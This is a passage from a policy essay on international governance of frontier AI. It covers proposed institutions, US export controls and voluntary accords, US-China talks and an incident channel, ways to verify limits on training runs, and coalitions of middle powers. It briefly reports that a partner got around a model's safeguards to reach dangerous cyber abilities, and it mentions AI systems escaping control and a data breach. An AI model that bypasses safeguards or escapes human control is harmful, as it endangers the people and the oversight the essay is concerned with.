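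Because the scrutiny starts before training, it would cover even models that a developer never means to release. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling at the rate Ho and colleagues cited, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in four years, a hundredth of the threshold. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise so that it would catch only the few largest systems. That keeps the burden light, but it also lets older dangerous abilities escape scrutiny. He acknowledged that the whole plan would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs.

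The second institution, an International AI Agency, would align national rules and check that members followed them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would promote the technology and help members benefit from it. Its staff would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later they would use cryptography to monitor chips remotely without seeing the work done on them, and eventually visit the largest data centres. The nuclear agency took thirteen years to reach its model agreement on inspections. Belfield thought the AI agency would probably consist of US allies, without China, because the US and China were hostile to each other, China was angry about chip controls and Western countries feared espionage.

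A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency's checks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states that lack the atomic agency's safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would similarly refuse large shipments of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the new agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standard could buy again. To prevent smuggling, members would register each chip, audit its chain of custody and eventually require hardware features that could reveal the chip's location or switch it off. Belfield thought the threat of losing access would remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody could stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He admitted that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that large buyers such as Saudi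 Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier systems together. His closest precedent was the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme in which allies share the cost and get tiered access based on their contributions. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, run a pilot project and expand it only if it succeeded. Chipmakers could then sell their newest products mainly, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Private developers would not be banned, but they would have to join to work at the frontier.

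Belfield ranked this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He put it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the low ranking on feasibility matters a good deal.

### Who would control the joint project

He concedes that the partnership would concentrate power by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Companies would have less freedom to experiment, and a single approach to training could have unintended effects on everything built from it. He responds that rising costs are already concentrating frontier work among very few developers, and that Congress and the courts could oversee the project.

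Congress and the courts answer to Americans, however, and the project would also affect people in other countries. Belfield expected the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, because a voting system could end in deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies could object and, as a last resort, leave. But leaving would become harder as the partnership grew, because a departing ally might lose access to the only frontier project. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would keep some leverage because the chip supply chain runs through them. Canada and Britain would contribute mainly skilled people, whom a government cannot withhold as easily as machinery.

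China would stay outside the joint project, but Belfield hoped the project could still reassure it, because a secret training run or a surprise attack is harder to arrange among several governments and companies than within one. The partners could share some test results with Beijing and perhaps accept inspections like those in nuclear arms control. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because if one escaped system could do worldwide harm, China's developers matter as much as America's. If China were cut off from advanced chips, it would have little reason to trust the inspections or to open its own laboratories in return.

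### The coalition idea at the G7 summit

At a closed-door lunch with heads of government during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called for a version of the allied coalition, led by the United States, to set rules for AI and manage its risks. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* attributes the account to unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. The companies made no immediate comment, and Carney's office did not respond. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lunch produced no binding outcome.

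Amodei's proposal partly resembled Belfield's, since he wanted countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on trade rules for chips that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum with shared testing standards and expert reviews of risk. His colleague Chris Lehane said that even the leaders from other countries accepted that the United States could lead in setting standards. American developers have an interest in rules written in Washington, so Carney's support, if reported correctly, would carry more weight than theirs.

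The leaders' joint statement was much more modest. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. The scheme would come close to Belfield's bargain if access depended on safety rules, but its reported purpose was to help the partners strengthen their cyber defences. The leaders took it up because of an action Washington had taken five days earlier.

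### The June halt and the voluntary measures

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the order barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from the models, and that the company had to suspend access for every customer. The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

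The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to abilities like those of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the technique simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. In late June, the Commerce Department let some approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, work with officials on security for these and future models, and report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to require licences again.

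The halt is the best evidence for American leadership, because a single order made one of the world's leading models unavailable to customers everywhere. It also exposed gaps. The warning came from Amazon, which suggests that the government could not yet rely on its own testing to find such flaws. Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, since they restrict what foreigners may use. A developer able to check every user's nationality might have kept serving Americans with the same faulty safeguards. The Pentagon had already classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even if that dispute played no part in the June halt, published criteria for halting a model would have made it easier to believe that safety was the only motive.

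Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, and other critics asked how officials decided whom to trust. The Hugging Face breach in July began inside OpenAI's own tests, so limits on release could not have prevented it.

The administration's general policy relies on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June, ten days before the halt, the White House published an executive order that set up a framework for developers of the most advanced models to give the government access before wider release. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, described its goal as preserving American dominance while preventing harm without mandatory rules. Early access could help officials find the next flaw themselves. Developers can refuse it, but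 since June they have known that the Commerce Department can stop a model it distrusts, so they may feel pressure to agree.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. An outside auditor could make the public less dependent on what developers choose to disclose, if the companies cannot pick a lenient one.

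### Agreement on lighter rules

The administration has shown that it can get rivals to agree on a text. In early September, ministers from the G20, a forum of the largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The principles call on countries to invest in research and help new technologies reach the market, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector-specific rules where they can and make new ones only for what those rules cannot handle, as MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* explains. *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that China and Russia supported the principles, which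 also advise against new regulatory bodies.

Governments can agree to regulate lightly much more easily than they can agree to restraint, because light regulation requires nobody to give up an advantage. The principles are therefore weak evidence that the United States could broker an agreement on restraint, though they show that it can bring the right governments together. Some participants wanted more than the principles offered. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cited recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Altman and Hassabis raised the need for international standards and oversight.

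G20 leaders are due to consider the principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, the dates given in WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The United States, as host, has cut the forum's sixteen working groups to four tracks, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists deregulation, energy and technological innovation as the main themes. Talks on restraining frontier AI are unlikely to start at a summit with that agenda.

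### Why the administration objects to global rules

On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said that Americans had invented AI and led the world in it, that it was bringing extraordinary growth to people everywhere, and that he did not want to destroy that potential. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has also warned that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China. He acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In September, he had agreed with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to create a channel for urgent messages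 about AI incidents.

The growth argument is weak against the rules that frontier safety needs. Rules like Belfield's would apply to a few developers and their largest training runs, and would barely affect most businesses that use AI. The argument about China is stronger. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty that only the United States obeyed would leave it worse off than no treaty. Even Belfield wanted the United States and its allies to have a clear lead, because a project far ahead of its rivals can spend more time on safety. But he would have used some of that lead to train models more slowly and test them better, whereas the administration has opposed any international rule that would require this.

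### Doubts among allies

American allies were trying to depend less on the United States before the June halt. The European Commission announced plans on 3 June for more European chips and cloud computing, and Canada followed a day later with a national strategy of public investment and closer alliances. When Anthropic's models went offline, Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said it showed how vulnerable other countries would be if they lost access to advanced models.

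Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron accepted that advanced models could pose security risks but warned that too nationalist an approach could undermine cooperation. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was warmer, saying that Europe and the United States had a shared interest in working together and praising American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

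Carney may well want both American leadership and less dependence on American companies, since a country with alternatives can bargain harder inside a coalition. But the June halt also showed the risk of using access to pressure allies. Each time Washington cuts them off, they have more reason to pay for other suppliers, and the next threat will be less effective. In Shenzhen, the day before Trump's speech, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk".

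### Whether a new policy would be enough

Part of the problem could change with the next president. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests, and Belfield built his first institution partly on that order. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The country's economic and military position hardly changed in those fifteen months, so it cannot by itself explain the present refusal. A future government could restore mandatory reporting without other countries' agreement, and most of the allies at Évian would probably welcome it.

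They would also remember how quickly the last order was revoked. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, and a treaty harder still, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty that President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

Other difficulties don't depend on who is president. Any president will worry that China might catch up during a pause, and China has good reason to distrust rules that its main rival would write and could enforce by withholding chips. A more cooperative American government could probably lead its allies, but it would need China's consent to any limit on Chinese developers.

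The United States could win that consent, and its allies' trust, more easily by accepting the checks it asks of others, as it once did with nuclear power. West Germany and Japan had complained that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their industries while exempting the nuclear powers. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, although the treaty would not require it, and the resulting agreement took effect in 1980. A similar offer for American data centres would mean giving up some secrecy, and would be a much larger concession than any the United States has yet offered on AI.

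## The case for China, alone or jointly with the United States

No American plan can bind Chinese developers unless the Chinese government agrees to it. China is the only country that comes close to the United States in frontier AI, and its government can regulate its companies at least as firmly as the US government can. China also supports a worldwide organisation for governing AI, which the Trump administration opposes.

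### China's proposals

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body to be based in Shanghai, and lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among its founders. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. After signing a founding treaty, most states have to ratify it before it binds them.

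Xi said that WAICO answered a call from the Global South, the world's developing countries. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) links WAICO to China's aim of making AI an international public good. That aim concerns access to the technology, while frontier safety requires preventing catastrophe, and a country can provide broad access while doing little to prevent catastrophe. Still, many governments want access most, and WAICO offers a seat to some of the 118 countries that Fudan University counts as outside every influential process. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference that every nation needed a seat at the table.

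China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan when it proposed the organisation in July 2025. Much of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, industry and training for developing countries. One point covers safety and calls for risk assessment, testing, shared information about threats and emergency response. The plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for this work and supports its scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance. A year before the plan, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

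The other part of the Chinese offer is cheap models that anyone can download. China wants the world to adopt them, and in September Xi asked the BRICS group of large emerging economies to set up an open-source AI community, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A government that runs such a model on its own computers does not need a foreign company's permission, which has been a strong selling point since Washington's June order against Anthropic.

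### Doubts about China as sole leader

Open models win followers for China, but they are a poor basis for leading on restraint. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can switch it off if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but cannot recall an open model once others have copied it, and users can often train away its safeguards. If an open Chinese model became capable enough to help someone design a pathogen, WAICO could do little about the copies already in circulation.

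WAICO also lacks the members that matter most for an agreement on restraint. The United States has not joined, and few of the founders could train a frontier system. India has stayed out because it distrusts China, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Xinhua reported that WAICO aims to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Those aims would suit a body that spreads technology and technical standards, but a body that carries out inspections would need powers that the reported terms do not mention.

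The Tribune also accuses Beijing of claiming moral leadership on governance while giving up nothing on capability. The accusation is fair about the pace of development but less fair about testing. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, notes that a Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for systems trained with about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Belfield chose. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, also requires tests for extreme risks before a release. China therefore has some precautionary measures in place, but it has not offered to delay a model.

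In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Miailhe had suggested treating China's response to such proposals as a test of whether it shared the willingness to slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The test was imperfect, because Amodei also wanted to keep restrictions on the chips China can buy, which made his proposal harder for Beijing to accept because it would slow China more than the United States.

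A pause that both sides obeyed would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse one, or to ask for chips or technology in return. Some Americans suspect that China would welcome a pause because it is behind, but this is true only if China could catch up during the pause.

### Why an agreement between the two could be enough

The United States and China hold most of the compute behind the leading systems, so an agreement between them would cover nearly every developer that could train a frontier model today, and only two governments would have to sign it. Unlike an American law or an alliance without China, it would also address the main American argument against regulation, that China would pull ahead while American companies obeyed the rules.

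An agreement between the United States and China would still have gaps, because a few developers work in other countries and downloaded models can be run anywhere. Like any partial coalition, the two countries could lower the risk of a catastrophe but not rule it out.

Each government also has to think it would gain from coordinating. GCSP finds that policymakers in both countries worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and, though scientists disagree more about this risk, systems that escape human control. Sharing these worries does not always give the two governments a shared interest, because if each mainly fears the other's AI, it has a reason to race. In September the head of China's spy agency warned that others could use American models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, against China's infrastructure. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, speaks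 of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Terrorism and loss of control are more promising topics for cooperation, because neither government wants a private group to make a pathogen or its own AI systems to ignore orders. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi could create political space for cooperation without a formal agreement, by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

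### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their mid-May summit in Beijing, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue dialogue on AI development and governance. Bessent told CNBC that month that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and spoke of rolling out American practices and values to the world.

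The Chinese version was a conversation about governance in general, while Bessent's was a narrow security measure on American terms. His protocol would also be hard to reconcile with China's open models, because anyone can download them, including terrorists. By September the two sides had made little progress, according to the Associated Press.

### Washington in September

Shortly before Xi's state visit, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York, and the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control'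 over AI* (2026).

In a summit fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. A day later, both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

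The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing valued the American position and respected its wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier post saying that China wanted to leave AI alone.

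The incident channel may be the most useful result of the three summits, but it needs a definition of an incident. The Tribune compares it with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Shortly before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

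GCSP suggests a definition that could fill the gap. It would include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. GCSP would have developers report within about 72 hours. Those 72 hours would have to start when a developer learned of its role, since Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. The channel also depends on each country requiring its own developers to report, because governments can only share what they know.

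### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said the next meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

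Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and the Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, both relied on the same CNBC interview. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention a military commitment.

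Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover weapons, so the accounts do not contradict each other. But China confirmed a similar promise in November 2024, when Xi met President Biden in Lima and both governments announced that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until China also confirms the Shenzhen understanding, the evidence for it is one American official's word. Its terms are also loose. Bessent did not define a "major" action, and a commander who approves a list of targets chosen by a machine is arguably involved. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI and would not affect how developers train or test it.

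Some reports described a firmer agreement than the leaders had reached. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that the two had agreed to establish minimum guardrails. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, gives a weaker version of the same NBC interview, in which Trump said they had agreed that guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, so they had not agreed on any particular guardrail.

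Trump soon claimed more himself, telling Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulation for safety reasons and wanted to work on sensible rules together, according to *Trump*, a Reuters report by Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026). In the same report, the Chinese embassy mentioned stronger coordination and human control but not joint rules. On 20 November Trump announced at the White House that "the two of us" would create joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) did not report what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

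The announcement is less of a reversal than it seems. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation, but guardrails set by only him and Xi would not be globalist. They may now be the only international rules he would accept.

### What rivals could safely share

Cooperation on safety can help a rival build better systems or find weaknesses in one's own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines which subjects carry the least danger, based on whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that joint work looks suitable on shared protocols and on ways to verify what developers are doing.

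Two laboratories could agree on protocols, such as a shared form for reporting incidents or shared steps for isolating a model under test, without showing each other the model. Better isolation in a Chinese laboratory would make Americans safer without making the Chinese model more capable. Verification research has a similar advantage, because a method for proving that a data centre has kept to a limit is useful to both sides and does little to improve the systems inside it.

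Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one, and the results show what a country's best model can do. Testers with direct access to a rival's model could also use its answers to train a competing system, a practice called distillation. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is therefore sensible if it means sharing procedures, such as who tests a model and when, but much riskier if it includes the test questions and scores.

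Nuclear rivals have done this kind of work before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking a treaty that limited underground tests. The two governments had signed the treaty in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990, after they agreed on better verification.

### Whether anyone could verify a deal

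David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, argued in September that China had already rejected a slower pace and that no one could check its promises. Contrasting this with the Cold War, he told Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

He is right that no tested system of verification exists for frontier AI. But the nuclear powers could not check everything either, so they chose promises they could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

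The equivalent for AI might be a limit on the largest training runs. These need huge data centres, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply, though not the work going on inside. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would then check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against those records. They would also track chips from the factory, so that none went missing.

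Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and checking any of those chips would reveal it. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method fails if the developer uses chips it never declared, and hiding chips will become easier as China makes more of its own. Each side would also have to trust the recording device. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in chips it sold to China, so they are unlikely to accept an American-made monitor that they had no part in designing.

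Verification can also deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In the earlier example of restraint under rivalry, cheating gains a party one point now and, once discovered, loses it one point in every later round. Let *d* be the value it places on the next round compared with the present one, and *q* the chance that the other side discovers the cheating. The later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, so restraint is the better choice when

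*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Value placed on the next round | Chance of detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 5% |
| 90% | about 11% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | about 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

Even inspectors who missed most violations would deter a patient government. But Sacks could reply that neither government is patient about AI. Trump often says that whoever leads in AI "wins", and if a single undetected violation could win the race, there might be no later chance to punish it. So the dispute with Sacks is partly about inspection methods and partly about whether a short lead in AI would be decisive.

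Distrust on the Chinese side is also an obstacle. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally on its own companies. If each government waits for the other to prove itself, those talks will not begin. The two governments could start with joint research on verification, which would not require either side to slow down or trust the other's promises while it was under way.

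Some useful agreements need little verification. A government that receives a warning about an escaped system can often confirm it by checking its own networks. If the other side stays silent about an attack, the victim may still discover it, as Hugging Face did, and ask why it wasn't warned.

### The countries outside the room

Even a deal that both sides could check would leave out almost everyone else. The Tribune complains that middle powers asked for a system open to all and the great powers offered "a duopoly's switchboard". Days before the Washington summit, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier models. They wanted mandatory tests, incident reports shared among governments and possibly a UN body to verify compliance. The Tribune fears that Washington and Beijing will instead settle the rules privately and present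 them to the world as already decided.

This objection has less force when applied to restraint, because countries without frontier developers would be safer if China and the United States restrained theirs. The Tribune also concedes that competition for markets may limit collusion, and it advises India to use that competition now to influence how the two powers define an incident and a dangerous capability.

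If an American or Chinese AI system broke into hospital computers in Kenya, the US-China channel would let the American and Chinese governments discuss the attack while the Kenyan government waited for news. Copying incident warnings to the country under attack would take little effort and would not require either power to share its secrets.

Excluding countries can also weaken a deal if they later acquire the technology. Three powers negotiated the 1963 test ban among themselves in Moscow, then opened it to everyone. More than a hundred states soon signed, but China did not, denouncing the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

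## The case for a coalition of middle powers and the European Union

Most countries that would be left out of a deal between the United States and China buy frontier AI rather than build it. Some are rich or populous enough that developers want their business, and a few make parts or machines that developers need. "Middle power" has no agreed definition, but a useful one for AI governance is any state other than the United States and China with enough economic, technical or diplomatic weight to affect what happens. A coalition of such states could broker agreements, as Canada and Norway did on landmines, or it could make safety a condition of selling AI in its members' markets. So far these countries have done much more to broker agreements than to set such conditions.

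### The call by Finland and Norway

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, organised their call for control of frontier models partly by text message. Støre said Canada's Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. The two leaders published the call on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and lists the first signatories.

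The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

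Only a government can make testing mandatory, so it is odd to request mandatory testing from companies. The signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also did not choose the capability thresholds, and Hindustan Times pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate these before the proposed institution could do anything.

The first 22 signatories included leaders from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 governments signed for themselves. The call remains open to other leaders.

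Apart from the United States and China, the notable absentees were India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, which Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* names as other significant players in AI. Their absence is a serious gap, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the French company Mistral is Europe's best-known model developer, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that Britain and France may have wanted to lead an initiative of their own. The British prime minister said he would rather develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

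AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

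Spielkamp is right that enforcement could start sooner than a treaty. Enforcement would probably also have done more than any new institution to prevent a domestic security failure like the Hugging Face breach. But his remedy would not reach a developer in a country with weak laws, which is the case the call's third request is meant to address. The two approaches are compatible, and the EU could do much of what he asks without waiting for anyone else.

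### The Paris Call

France produced its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did Bessent for the United States. Arab48 noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU's AI law is more developed than that of any country taking part.

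The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. The signatories would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Developers would disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

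The Canadian prime minister's office lists six countries as signatories of the AI safety declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces this list, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

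Five of the six had already signed in September, so France was the only new government. Fifteen of the twenty countries that signed in September did not sign this time, though most of them had not attended the meeting. The gain was in companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signing. Independent evaluators need the cooperation of companies like these to get access to frontier models. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

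Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology-law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The promise on liability is probably the most useful part, because each government can keep it by changing its own law. If courts in the Netherlands or Canada could make a foreign developer pay for damage its escaped system did there, the developer would have a reason to prevent escapes even if its home government had signed no agreement.

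### How market-access conditions work

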